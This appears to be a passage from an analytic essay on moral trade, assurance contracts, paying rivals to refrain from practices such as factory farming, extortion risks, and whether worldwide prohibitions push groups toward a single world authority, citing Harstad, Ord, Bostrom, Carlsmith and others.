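Experiments suggest that norms influence giving even among strangers. In a typical design, each of four players receives $10 and can put any amount into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A dollar in the pot returns 50 cents to the giver and gives the others $1.50 between them. Purely selfish players would give nothing, but real players usually give about half at first and less as the rounds go on. "Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?" (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reports a set of such experiments in which most groups gave 40–60% of what they had and economics graduate students gave about 20%.

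These results don't transfer easily to billions of people, because the experiments use small groups and modest sums. Giving also declines over rounds, which is a bad sign for a public good that needs money indefinitely. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, surveyed the early experiments and found that many factors affect giving and interact in unknown ways. He concluded that "nothing is known for sure".

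### Pledges that depend on other pledges

People could also write a contract that binds them only if enough others sign. Economists call this an *assurance contract*, and it provides the assurance Friedman thought was missing. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter similarly collect money only if a project reaches its target. But most of their backers expect a copy of the product, which people who don't pay won't get. Lighthouses may once have been funded in a similar way, since ships that used the harbour paid fees, but nobody can withhold a moral public good from someone who didn't pay.

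If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is in everyone's interest, because a single refusal leaves everyone with nothing. But one confused, stubborn or overlooked person can block the contract, so, like a worldwide prohibition, it is likely to fail once enough people are involved.

A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can take effect even if a few refuse, but then each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't pay. Forethought gives an example of a thousand people who each value a dollar of consensium at 1% of a dollar of self-sims. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1, and the fund reaches at least $900, which is worth at least $9 to each person. Your signature determines whether the contract takes effect only when exactly 899 others sign. Signing is therefore worthwhile only if, given that the contract takes effect with your signature, there is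 more than a one in nine chance that it would have failed without you.

In equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. Otherwise they all get nothing, even though each could have received $9 for $1.

Larger populations help if the value each person places on consensium stays the same, because more people contribute to something everyone enjoys. For 100 million people who value consensium at 0.1% of self-sims, Forethought calculates a 99% chance of success. If they value it at 0.001%, the contract almost always fails, even though success would give each person a benefit worth $900 for a $1 contribution. Forethought reports a 0.001% chance of success in this case, but its formula gives about 0.1%.

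A *dominant assurance contract*, proposed by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, also pays the signers a small bonus if the contract fails. This makes signing more attractive to people who expect failure, and it rules out the outcome in which nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to. But people may still not sign because they hope others will pay. In Forethought's example of a thousand people, a bonus of 10 cents each raises the chance of success from about 33% to a little over 40%. Somebody also has to fund the bonuses, which total almost $90 when the contract narrowly fails.

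Forethought found similar problems with other voluntary schemes. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, with a larger match for projects that have many donors, but someone has to provide the matching money. Saijo and Yamato (2010) proved that no scheme in certain classes of one-shot voluntary schemes can guarantee that everyone will contribute to a good that nobody can be excluded from. Schemes with several rounds, in which people see who has paid before, may do better and seem the most promising to study, though Forethought says it has spent less time on them. In the weakest-link experiments, letting players see one another's choices helped restore coordination, but those players all wanted the same result and had no reason to free-ride.

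### Rewriting one's own values

More capable minds might seem likely to solve these problems. If everyone's preferences were visible and everyone chose rationally, the designer of a unanimous contract could work out who would gain from it and offer it only to them. They would all sign, because each would know that refusing meant losing the good.

Forethought objects that someone who expects such an offer could first alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about consensium. She would then refuse any contract that made her pay, and the designer, knowing this, would leave her out. The others would still pay, so by her original values she would have both the good and her money. In the ten-billion-person example, she would get 755 instead of 505. Everyone else has the same incentive, so they would all alter their minds and nobody would sign.

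The designer could promise in advance to make the contract depend on everyone who had ever cared about the good. If a participant then altered her mind to stop caring about it, she would refuse to join and the contract would fail, so the change would be a mistake by her original values. But she could try to alter her mind before the designer made the promise, which would start a race to commit first. Forethought thinks these problems may have no solution, which is largely why it prefers taxes.

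The worry depends on the strong assumptions that people could edit a single value without disturbing the rest, and that they would stop caring about something to save money. Many who care about ending factory farming would find giving up that value for money repugnant. But a few who don't could be enough to cause the problem, because a contract that leaves them out lets them keep their money, and others might be tempted to follow them.

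Alternatively, people's choices may be evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. This would remove the temptation to free-ride even without a contract, but the argument depends on contested views about rational choice.

### When an agreement doesn't help

Forethought's $99 trillion depends on the shape of people's preferences. Many people today seem to spend a fixed fraction of their income on others, whatever it achieves. When they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give much more. An agreement that makes each dollar of consensium 10 billion times as effective wouldn't lead such people to spend more on it. Dividing wealth differently wouldn't change their total spending on it either. Unlike Ann and Bob, who care about the total amount of the good, these people care about what they themselves give.

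If people benefit less from each additional unit of both personal and shared goods as they get more of them, agreement still helps, but dividing power without it is harmful. Suppose a person's wellbeing is √x + 0.5√g, where x is their personal spending and g is total spending on the shared good. The same wealth could belong to one ruler or be split equally among a hundred people.

| Who decides | Fraction of all wealth spent on the shared good |
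|---|---|
| One ruler | 20% |
| 100 people, separately | 0.25% |
| 100 people, by agreement | 96% |

A ruler soon has most of what he wants for himself, so he gains more by spending his next dollar on the shared good. A hundred people each have their own wants to satisfy, and each can leave the shared good to the others. Anyone who wants to spread power widely to fund shared goals should therefore be confident that people will manage to agree to pay for them.

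Even when people agree to fund a shared good together, a single ruler would sometimes spend more on it. Suppose each person values the first unit of resources they keep at 1, any further units they keep at nothing, and each unit spent on the shared good at 0.005. A ruler with 1,000 units keeps one and spends 999 on the shared good. If the same resources are split among a hundred people, each person has ten units and also keeps one, because if they all gave up that last unit, each would gain only 0.5. They therefore spend 900 units on the shared good. The difference is small here, but it grows with the number of people.

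If people's values are entirely different, there is nothing they would all agree to fund, and if their values are identical, they will fund the same things without an agreement. In between, they may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of self-sims (simulations of himself) at 1, a unit of benefit to his nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium (a good that everyone values) at 0.0001. A billion of the world's 10 billion people share his nationalism. If each of them gives one unit to the nation, the total is worth 10 million to him. If all 10 billion people each give one unit to consensium, the total is worth only 1 million to him, so he joins the nationalists.

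Some coalitions may fund things that other people consider worthless or bad. Forethought's examples are excessive punishment for wrongdoers and leaving large parts of space as nature preserves. It counts such preserves as having no value, but a preservationist would reply that untouched places are a good that many people want and nobody will pay for alone.

Working together may also make a group easier to threaten, since an enemy needs to find only one thing that all its members hate. Forethought doesn't think this risk would cancel the gains from cooperation for most people, judged by their own values. The risk would be worse for the minimisers, who have more to lose from threats and less to gain from the flourishing that everyone else has agreed to fund.

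## Can other groups be paid to refrain?

The abolitionists can't close a factory farm on somebody else's land, but they own a quarter of the world's resources. The farm's owner may want some of those resources, so the abolitionists could pay him to stop.

Ronald Coase gave the classic argument for such bargains in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960). Suppose a farmer earns $100 a year more by keeping hens in cages than by keeping them outdoors, and his neighbour would pay $150 a year to see the cages go. Any payment between $100 and $150 leaves both of them better off. Later economists turned this into the Coase theorem, which Harstad (2012) summarises in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*. If property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people reach an efficient outcome, and they reach the same one whoever held the rights first. If the law had let the neighbour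 forbid cages, the hens would still have ended up outdoors, because the farmer would have offered her at most $100 for permission and she would have refused.

The starting rights still decide who pays. The farm's owner has the rights over his own share, so the abolitionists have to pay. The starting rights can also change the outcome when a large part of someone's real income is at stake, as with the shepherd and her valley.

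In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) extends the idea to moral disagreement, defining moral trade as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how animals suffer, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor and doesn't think animals matter morally. Without either changing their mind, they agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul loses a little convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Ord also counts it as moral trade if Victoria pays someone to become a vegetarian, which is closer to what the abolitionists have in mind.

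### What abstention costs

An owner will refrain if the payment makes up for what he loses. How much he loses depends on what he wants and on how much the buyer asks him to give up.

Suppose there are 100 identical galaxies. Preservationists own 25 and want a 26th left wild, but its owner wants to fill as much space as he can with shrines. He will leave it empty only in exchange for another galaxy. If the preservationists give him one of theirs, he fills that one instead, and there are still 25 wild galaxies. The trade helps them only if they care which galaxies stay wild. For instance, they might give up three ordinary ones to protect the Milky Way. They could never get a ban on all settlement this way, because they would be compensating the settlers with places to settle.

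A rival who only has to change his methods charges much less. Suppose the abolitionists hold a share s, everyone else holds 1 − s, and giving up factory farming makes everyone else's resources less productive by a fraction e. To leave the others as well off as before, the abolitionists must give them

(1 − s) × e/(1 − e).

If s is a quarter and e is 1%, the payment comes to 0.76% of all resources, or 3% of what the abolitionists own. They can afford it only if e is no larger than s.

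| Loss from giving up the method (e) | Buyers own 1% | Buyers own 10% | Buyers own 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% of their holdings | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 1% | All of them | 9.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 11 times what they own | All of them | 33% |

Abolitionists with a quarter of the world could therefore end the practice by paying the owners 3% of that share. But the owners can refuse, so the abolitionists' guaranteed value is still zero, and they could not be sure of ending the practice even with 99% of the world.

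Paying owners to refrain can also be cheaper than buying them out. An owner with a linear value won't sell a unit of resources for less than a unit, and the buyer then has to guard it. Paying him to change his methods costs e/(1 − e) units for each unit he owns, which is less than one if the forbidden method is less than twice as productive as its replacement.

For factory farming, e may be small. If the world spends 2% of its resources on meat and eggs, and humane farming costs 50% more, e is about 1%. If the world then becomes a thousand times richer and eats the same amount of meat, e falls to about 0.001%, and a group with only 1% of all resources could cover the loss with 0.1% of what it owns.

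Satiable rivals should need the least compensation to refrain, but that depends on what the buyer offers. The villagers from earlier own a quarter of all resources and need only a thousandth to be half satisfied, so they would barely notice gaining or losing a galaxy. The buyer has to offer something they still want, such as safety. Suppose the villagers face a 1% risk of losing everything to an invasion, and the buyer can remove that risk. By the villagers' formula, a secure 7% of all resources is as good as a quarter held at that risk, so they would give up nearly three-quarters of their holdings for the guarantee.

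Location can play the same role. In an example from Forethought, most people have common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia and leaves every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, so each side gets nearly everything it wants.

This bargain may not stay available. Forethought notes that people might settle for much less now, while they still have unmet satiable wants, than they would later. If the buyer waits, the villagers may have already met those wants and want galaxies instead.

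### The last seller

Forethought introduces moral trade with the example of a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He buys most of them despite owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but museums keep some, and a few private owners won't sell for sentimental reasons. The example is meant to be encouraging, and it is for a collector. But an abolitionist who bought out most of the farms would still not have what she wanted, because the rest would keep operating.

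The owner of the last farm also has a lot of power over the price. Suppose 100 owners would each lose $1 million by closing, and an end to factory farming is worth $500 million to the abolitionists. If the abolitionists buy 99 farms for $99 million, they can't get that money back, and the last owner can ask for nearly $500 million. Owners can foresee this, so they all want to sell last.

The abolitionists could offer to pay only if all 100 owners sign. That protects their money but lets any one owner block the deal. If each owner demands $6 million, the total is more than the abolitionists will pay, and the farms stay open.

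If the abolitionists could settle for closing 95 farms out of 100, they would buy the cheapest 95, and no single owner could force them to pay an inflated price. The minimisers are already in that position, since each farm that closes reduces total suffering whatever happens to the rest. Holdouts are mostly a problem for people who want a worldwide prohibition, because that is a weakest-link good, which fails if even one farm stays open.

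### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

When one farm closes, its customers look for another. In climate policy this is called leakage, and economists measure it as the rise in emissions outside a group of countries divided by the group's own cut. Harstad reports that most estimates lie between 5% and 25%. A long-term estimate by the economist Mustafa Babiker, whose model allowed firms to enter and exit the market, goes up to 130%, in which case the cuts would increase total emissions.

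Leakage works through prices. If a coalition of countries burns less coal, the price falls and other countries burn more. If the coalition mines less, the price rises and other countries mine more. Harstad proposes that the coalition buy coal deposits abroad and leave them unmined.

Suppose coal will sell for $60 a tonne once the policy is in place, and each tonne burned does $20 of harm to the coalition. A deposit that costs $55 a tonne to mine earns its owner only $5 a tonne. Any price between $5 and $20 a tonne leaves both sides better off, so the coalition buys the deposit and leaves it unmined. It does the same with every foreign deposit that costs between $40 and $60 a tonne to mine.

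The foreign owners are then left with coal that costs less than $40 to mine, which they would mine anyway. A slightly higher price no longer brings new mines into use, because the coalition owns all the mines close to the margin. The coalition can now cut its mining without causing more mining elsewhere. It also has no reason to tax its consumption, so everyone faces the same fuel price. Harstad proves that once no pair of countries can gain by trading another deposit, the result is as efficient as if all countries had cooperated.

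Groups have been paid to refrain before. In 1987, Conservation International and the Frank Weeden Foundation bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000. In exchange, Bolivia agreed to protect nearly 4 million acres of forest and grassland, at a cost of about two and a half cents an acre.

The advice suits the minimisers better than the abolitionists. Harstad's coalition doesn't buy the deposit that costs $10 a tonne to mine, because its owner would want $50 a tonne to leave it unmined and the coal does only $20 of harm. Some coal is therefore still burned in an efficient outcome. The abolitionists would need to pay every farm to stop, including the most profitable ones.

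Harstad himself lists other limits. If a country can sell deposits it would never have found otherwise, it has a reason to search for more. It may also nationalise a deposit after selling it. And if sellers have all the bargaining power, they can charge buyers for the whole benefit of the deal.

### Why buyers wait and sellers destroy

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) offers an explanation for why nobody was buying deposits on a large scale, even though it seems like a good idea. The buyer of an ordinary good has to buy it to enjoy it, but somebody who wants a forest to stay standing already enjoys it for free as long as the owner doesn't cut it down.

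If the owner expects the buyer to pay soon, he keeps the forest and waits for the money, so the buyer has no reason to pay. If the owner is sure to cut, the buyer hurries to pay, so the owner does better by waiting. Neither situation can last. In the steady outcome, there is some chance each year that the buyer pays and, if he doesn't, some chance that the owner cuts.

A numerical example shows how large these chances might be. The forest is worth $100 million to the owner as timber and $300 million to the buyer if it stands forever. The price is $150 million, and both sides value a dollar next year at 95 cents today.

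1. The owner can cut now for $100 million or wait a year. If the buyer pays next year with probability b, waiting is worth 0.95 × (100 + 50b) million. The two are equal when b is about 10.5%.
2. The buyer gains $150 million by paying now. If he waits and the forest survives, he gets a year of standing forest, worth $15 million, and the chance to pay a year later, worth 0.95 × 150 = $142.5 million. Together that is $157.5 million, which is better than paying now unless there is a risk of losing the forest. The two are equal when the owner cuts with a probability of about 4.8%.

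Over the years, these chances add up to about a 29% chance that the forest ends up as timber. A sale would have made the two sides $200 million better off in total.

The owner also has an incentive to make destroying the forest more profitable. If he builds a road that raises the timber's value to $120 million, the buyer's yearly chance of paying doubles to 21%. He gains nothing by making the forest more beautiful.

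Harstad gives two examples from outside the model. Villagers in the Solomon Islands had agreed with the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, to protect dolphins in exchange for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. They received little of the money and killed as many as 900 dolphins. In a Roman legend, a woman offered King Tarquinius nine books of prophecy, but he thought the price was too high. She burned three and asked the same price for the remaining six, then burned three more, and he paid the original price for the last three.

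The result depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to avoid negotiating, because if the owner could force him to negotiate, they would agree at once. The same game also has efficient equilibria, which Harstad rules out by requiring, for example, that behaviour not depend on past events that no longer matter. A buyer who could bind himself to pay on a fixed date would also avoid the problem.

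This trap affects preservationists more than abolitionists. Preservationists like the world as it is, so waiting doesn't hurt them until the settlers arrive. Abolitionists dislike every year the farms stay open, so they have a reason to pay now.

### Uganda and Ecuador

The best evidence that people will refrain in exchange for money comes from western Uganda. In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) studied 121 villages and offered payments to forest owners in 60 randomly chosen ones. The sample was 1,099 landowners, according to the research centre J-PAL. Owners who conserved their forest received 70,000 Ugandan shillings per hectare (about $28 at the time) each year for two years. The researchers measured tree cover from satellite images.

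Tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages with payments and by 9.1% in the others, so the offer cut the loss by more than half. The researchers looked for evidence that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land and found none. They valued the delay in carbon emissions at $1.11 per tonne, 2.4 times the cost of $0.46. Jayachandran told Mongabay (2017), an environmental news site, that many other environmental policies cost more than the carbon they avoid is worth.

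I find this encouraging where people cut trees because they need the money. It is less encouraging for a prohibition on cutting, which a 4.2% loss violates as surely as a 9.1% loss. The payments also ran for only two years and only delayed the cutting.

The trial also shows how hard it is to pay only for restraint that wouldn't have happened anyway. Out of every 100 hectares, about 91 would have stood without any offer, about four were lost despite it, and the offer saved about five. A programme that enrolled every hectare would have paid for 96 standing hectares to save those five. The trial's scheme was still worth the money because the payments were so low.

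Ecuador tried to sell restraint on a larger scale. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered not to drill for the oil under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if the rest of the world paid about $3.6 billion, roughly half of what the country expected to earn from it. In Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change?* (2012), Harstad said his results had strengthened his belief in such projects. By August 2013 Ecuador had received about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the sum, and Correa abandoned the plan. Drilling began in 2016. In a referendum in August 2023, about 59% of voters chose to stop it and leave the oil in the ground.

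This looks a lot like Harstad's model, in which buyers put off paying and the seller eventually consumes the good. It isn't a clean test of the model, because each donor could also let other donors pay, and some may have doubted that later governments would keep Correa's promise. The vote suggests another reason for a buyer to hold back. Countries that had paid nothing eventually got the promise of a closed oilfield because enough Ecuadorians wanted it themselves, although the wells had been running for seven years by then.

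### Promises that have to last

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust, which he divides into two problems. One is a lack of *factual trust*, or confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Victoria has to believe that Paul isn't eating steak when she's away. Ord suggests checking up on the other side, calling off the deal if someone cheats, or having each side put money in escrow, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. The escrow has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. To deter someone who can gain $10,000 by cheating and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, it has to be more than $100,000.

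*Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other side wouldn't have done the same thing without the deal. Contracts can't help with this, since Paul may not know whether he was about to give up meat anyway. The problem gets worse the longer a deal lasts, and Ord thinks such deals work best for short periods and between people who know each other's character.

A ban on factory farming has to last indefinitely and cover strangers. One option is to rent restraint instead of buying it, so that payments stop if the promise is broken. In Harstad's 2013 model, renting beats buying when the buyer values conservation little, the seller values consumption highly, and protecting the good himself would be expensive for the buyer. The published version, *The market for conservation and other hostages* (Harstad 2016), gives only the last two conditions. Harstad thinks this explains why people buy land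 for conservation at home but rent it abroad.

That argument for renting is weaker when the galaxy is far away, because the buyer won't know to stop paying until news of a breach arrives. Suppose the owners live 50,000 light years away and break the agreement by building. The news takes 50,000 years to reach the buyer, and the payments already on their way keep arriving for another 50,000 years, so the owners can collect rent for 100,000 years after they start building.

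Forethought is more hopeful about enforcement. It expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts ironclad and nearly eliminate the costs of finding and arranging deals. The cheating and the delay might then matter less, because the owners could bind themselves in advance. Counterfactual trust would be harder to fix, unless AI could also work out what people would have done without an offer.

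Paying rivals to refrain is also harder when they value the practice itself. Someone who cages hens because it's cheap will stop if he is paid the extra cost of farming without cages. If he believes that his god commands the practice, or he enjoys the cruelty, no other method will satisfy him. He will want at least what the practice is worth to him, and he may refuse any price.

Even then, opponents may be able to trade over something else. Ord imagines that Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Applied to factory farming, a deal like this would save both sides the cost of lobbying but leave the farms as they are.

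Few people have tried to organise such trades. Websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair let voters in different American states swap votes in the 2000 and 2004 elections. Several closed for fear of prosecution, though a court later ruled them legal. Repledge, set up before the 2012 election, would have matched donations to the Democrats against donations to the Republicans and sent both to charity, but it went offline before making any trades.

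### The likeliest route, and what it rewards

Moorhouse and MacAskill still think that trade between groups is the most likely way for humanity to reach a very good future. They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best. They expect groups to differ in whether they want planets to live on or beautiful regions left alone, whether they care about having resources nearby, how patient they are, and how they view risk. Each difference is a chance to trade. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, and it costs little to treat them well, a minority that cares a lot could pay for better treatment, and its rivals would have to change only their methods.

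They are less hopeful about trade between groups with linear values. Two such groups gain from a deal only if the same resources can serve both. For example, if one wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, they can create minds that have both. Groups whose values seem similar may have the least to offer each other. Two faiths that agree on the importance of worship but not on which god to worship can't build a temple that satisfies both. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of the best possible value. The chance of trade is one reason his guess isn't lower.

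Their main warning is about threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can offer to stop mistreating the animals she would have kept anyway, which is trade. Or she can start mistreating animals so that Bob will pay her to stop. If she does this, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed, whether he pays or not.

An honest seller asks for at least what he would lose, which came to 3% of the abolitionists' holdings in the earlier example, while someone making a threat bases his price on what the buyer would lose, which could be everything the abolitionists own. Suppose it costs $1 million to open a farm that nobody needs, and the abolitionists would pay $5 million to close it. Then anyone with $1 million can make a profit by opening one, and people who see the abolitionists pay will learn that the threat works.

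Ord noticed a milder version, in which someone who doesn't care about animals starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He thinks such behaviour could eliminate much of the value of moral trade in some areas but is unlikely to make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers they saw were doing harm. That seems right about voluntary offers. It's less reassuring about threats, because Alice may have committed herself to carrying hers out, and then the animals suffer if Bob refuses.

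Forethought adds that even if nobody ever carries out a threat, people with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing than others to make threats. Forethought is not sure that groups would agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

The abolitionists could try to separate trade from threats by paying only for farms that existed before they announced the offer. This removes the reason to open new farms, as long as everyone believes that the abolitionists won't pay for those later. But they want no farms anywhere, so a new one undoes everything they have paid for, and its owner knows how much they would pay to have it closed.

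## Do worldwide goals lead towards a single world authority?

Even if the abolitionists paid every factory farm owner to close, a new farm could open the next day. Someone with the power to ban factory farming everywhere could prevent that. A group that can't persuade or pay everyone else might therefore try to take control of the world. Whether this makes sense by its own values depends on how much it could expect to achieve otherwise.

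### A share or a bid for control

Suppose a group can either keep its share s of all resources or fight for all of them. It wins with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the resources. If it loses, it is left with nothing. Let s and p both be 0.3, so that the group's chance of winning matches its strength, and let d be 0.2.

The gardeners get 0.3 if they keep their share. If they bid, they have a 30% chance of controlling the 80% of the world that survives, which is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The villagers, who need only a thousandth of all resources to be half satisfied, already have nearly everything they want, and a bid would put it at risk. Suppose the abolitionists have a 5% chance of seeing factory farming end everywhere in a divided world, perhaps because people lose their taste for cheap meat. A bid gives them a 30% chance, because a ruler of the whole world could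 forbid it.

| Group | Keeps its 30% | Bids for control |
|---|---|---|
| Gardeners (linear, own territory) | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Villagers (satiable, own territory) | 0.998 | 0.30 |
| Abolitionists (worldwide prohibition) | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Only the abolitionists gain from the bid. They need a better than 5% chance of winning, while the gardeners need better than 37.5% and the villagers better than 99.8%. The destruction doesn't deter the abolitionists either, because if they won a war that ruined nine-tenths of the world, the remaining tenth would still have no factory farms.

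Few people care only about a single prohibition. Suppose someone gives some weight to ending factory farming and the rest to gardens. With these numbers, the bid is better for them if the prohibition gets more than about 19% of the weight.

The calculation depends heavily on the 5%. If giving up factory farming makes resources 1% less productive, abolitionists with 30% of the world could compensate everyone else with about 2.4% of their share. If that offer had a one in three chance of ending the practice, they would do better to make the offer than to fight. Fighting would also be worth less than the 5% they started with if a new ruler had less than a one in six chance of keeping the ban in force.

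Gardeners could also gain from a bid, because the groups in a divided world may have to stay armed for ever, while a final winner can disarm. If arms take up more than a fifth of each group's resources, the gardeners' 0.3 falls below 0.24 and a bid becomes worthwhile for them.

### When caring about the whole world means giving way

Dai's button game shows the opposite effect. Player A could press a button that might ruin both players or pass it to B, who would press it, but A surrenders instead.

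A values a world of its own at 3, a world under B at 2 and ruin at 0. Pressing the button gives A only a 60% chance of winning, which is worth 1.8 (0.6 × 3), so A gives way. If A valued B's victory at 1.5, it would press. The maximisers don't mind who creates happiness, so they could easily be in A's position if their rivals would create a fair amount of it.

Now suppose A is the abolitionists and B would cover the world with factory farms, an outcome they value at −1, below ruin. Surrendering gives them −1. Passing gives them −0.6, because B presses and has a 60% chance of winning. Pressing gives them 1.8, and they would press even if their own chance of winning were 1%. So concern for the whole world can make a group very cautious or very reckless, depending on how it compares its rival's world with a ruined one.

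Dai offered the game as a reason to doubt strategy-stealing, but another participant in the discussion pointed out that most of the failures on Christiano's list have other causes. Still, when a group that wants to forbid something everywhere negotiates with people who don't care about the rest of the world, those people will often have B's advantage.

### The case for a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world that has settled such conflicts at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single top-level decision-making agency. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

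A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overthrow might be one too. Bostrom adds that a singleton needn't have a ruler, since all advanced cultures might come to share the same values, or a moral code might spread until everyone follows it. A singleton can contain people with very different goals, as a liberal state does. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

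Abolitionists might find the moral code the most attractive form. Its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, so outsiders have a reason to join. Suppose that trading with the whole world adds 5% to a group's income, that followers trade only with followers and outsiders only with outsiders, and that following the code costs 1% of income. When 60% of the world follows the code, an outsider gains 2% whether it joins (60% of the 5%, minus the 1% cost) or stays out (40% of the 5%). Above 60%, joining pays more, and the code can spread by itself until the only outsiders left are those who value the forbidden practice for its own sake. Someone who values the practice at 10% of their income would still refuse to join.

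Any singleton can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples are dangerous arms races, a race into space that burns up the resources the settlers came for, a single state or elite using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else, and evolution toward a terrible outcome. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he describes scenarios of this last kind, in which life keeps getting more complex and intelligent while everything we care about gradually disappears. He argues that under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help future beings survive and multiply. He doesn't claim that these scenarios will happen, but he argues against assuming that evolution will turn out well.

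This matters for a worldwide prohibition because obeying one usually puts a group at some disadvantage. Suppose half the world's groups obey a ban and the other half grow faster by a hundredth of a percent a year. After about 46,000 years, which is less time than light takes to cross the galaxy, the groups that break the ban would have 99% of all resources.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. Human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and he takes this trend as evidence that one will form. The evidence is weak, since the number of independent powers has never fallen to one. He expects surveillance, lie detection and AI to help a singleton form, and cryptography to make some kinds of singleton harder to create.

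### What Carlsmith would constrain, and what he fears

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that agreements can end races that everyone regrets. But locust-like rivals would refuse such an agreement, and he concludes that in that case the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over which values arise and gain power.

Carlsmith fears the kind of power this takes. He compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children so that none of them could overthrow him. People who ask for more control from above picture the version they like best, but they may get one that is incompetent, stagnant or totalitarian. Carlsmith also worries that it could act like a guild or monopoly, doing worse work and preventing anyone else from doing better.

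At one of Carlsmith's talks, somebody suggested a narrower rule that allows all values except locust-like ones. Carlsmith added that sadists would be a separate problem. He agreed that a short list of banned values would make things easier, but said people would still have to check each way in which good values might be at a disadvantage. Another questioner pointed out that a civilisation that had limited its growth might later meet aliens that hadn't. Carlsmith accepted that such a civilisation would lose or be drawn into an arms race, but he guesses that life is so rare that we won't meet anyone.

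One reader of the talk thought all this less urgent. He puts the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, so he estimates that doing nothing about locust-like groups would lose only about 20% of the future's value. That estimate applies to someone who loses only what attackers take. Someone who wants a practice banned everywhere is worse off if defence is easy, because groups that break the ban can defend themselves too.

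### Could humanity stick to a decision?

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi thinks humanity may not be able to choose its future. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farming societies won the fights over land. Within a few thousand years nearly everyone was a farmer, although nobody had decided on this outcome.

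Assadi sees three things that might prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or such a strong advantage for defenders that groups can safely ignore their competitors. If he is right that nothing else would work, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

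Someone who thinks each of these is as likely as not has to accept at least a 12.5% chance. To get the figure below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident in each safeguard, even assuming that the ones before it had failed. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and he doesn't argue for any particular estimate.

A defensive advantage, the last of the three, would help the gardeners and villagers but not the abolitionists, because nobody can enforce a ban in a place they can't reach. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for millennia because farmers had no ships that could reach them, and a group with its own remote galaxy might do the same.

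A world government might not last. Assadi notes that one which broke up after a million years would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time before Earth stops supporting life. A single authority would still be much more likely to keep a ban than many separate groups would. If each of a hundred independent groups has a 1% chance of abandoning a ban in any century, there is almost no chance that all of them will keep it for ten centuries. A single authority with the same 1% chance per century has a 90% chance of keeping it that long. Over a hundred centuries, though, its chance falls to 37%, and if it abandons the ban, it does so everywhere at once.

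Better technology could change the 1%. Assadi suggests that AI systems could preserve a civilisation's values for as long as it liked, because the systems needn't age, engineers can copy them, and anyone who noticed their goals drifting could restore an earlier version. Carlsmith is less sure. Anyone trying to hold values steady would have to foresee conflicts inside the system as well as threats from outside, and prevent drift without preventing people from learning. Selection happens among firms, ideas and habits as well as among states, and he doubts that anyone could or should stop all of it.

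Assadi also points out that if competitive pressure shapes history more than leaders' decisions do, a decision to resist that pressure will probably fail too. He measures the problem's tractability by how much the best achievable effort would lower the risk, and he suspects that this reduction is small compared with more acute dangers.

### What enforcers must be able to see and stop

A worldwide goal may require much less than a singleton. An arrangement with fewer powers could be enough if it can detect and stop what the goal forbids.

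**A narrow treaty with inspectors** is the smallest step towards a world authority. Countries have cut their use of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government. Assadi also describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved on by one spot each day. They watched one another and needed no outside police. This probably worked partly because a fisher who found someone else in his spot would notice at once and have good reason to complain. But when a factory farm opens on a distant continent, people elsewhere lose nothing comparable, the animals can't report it, and the neighbours may not mind.

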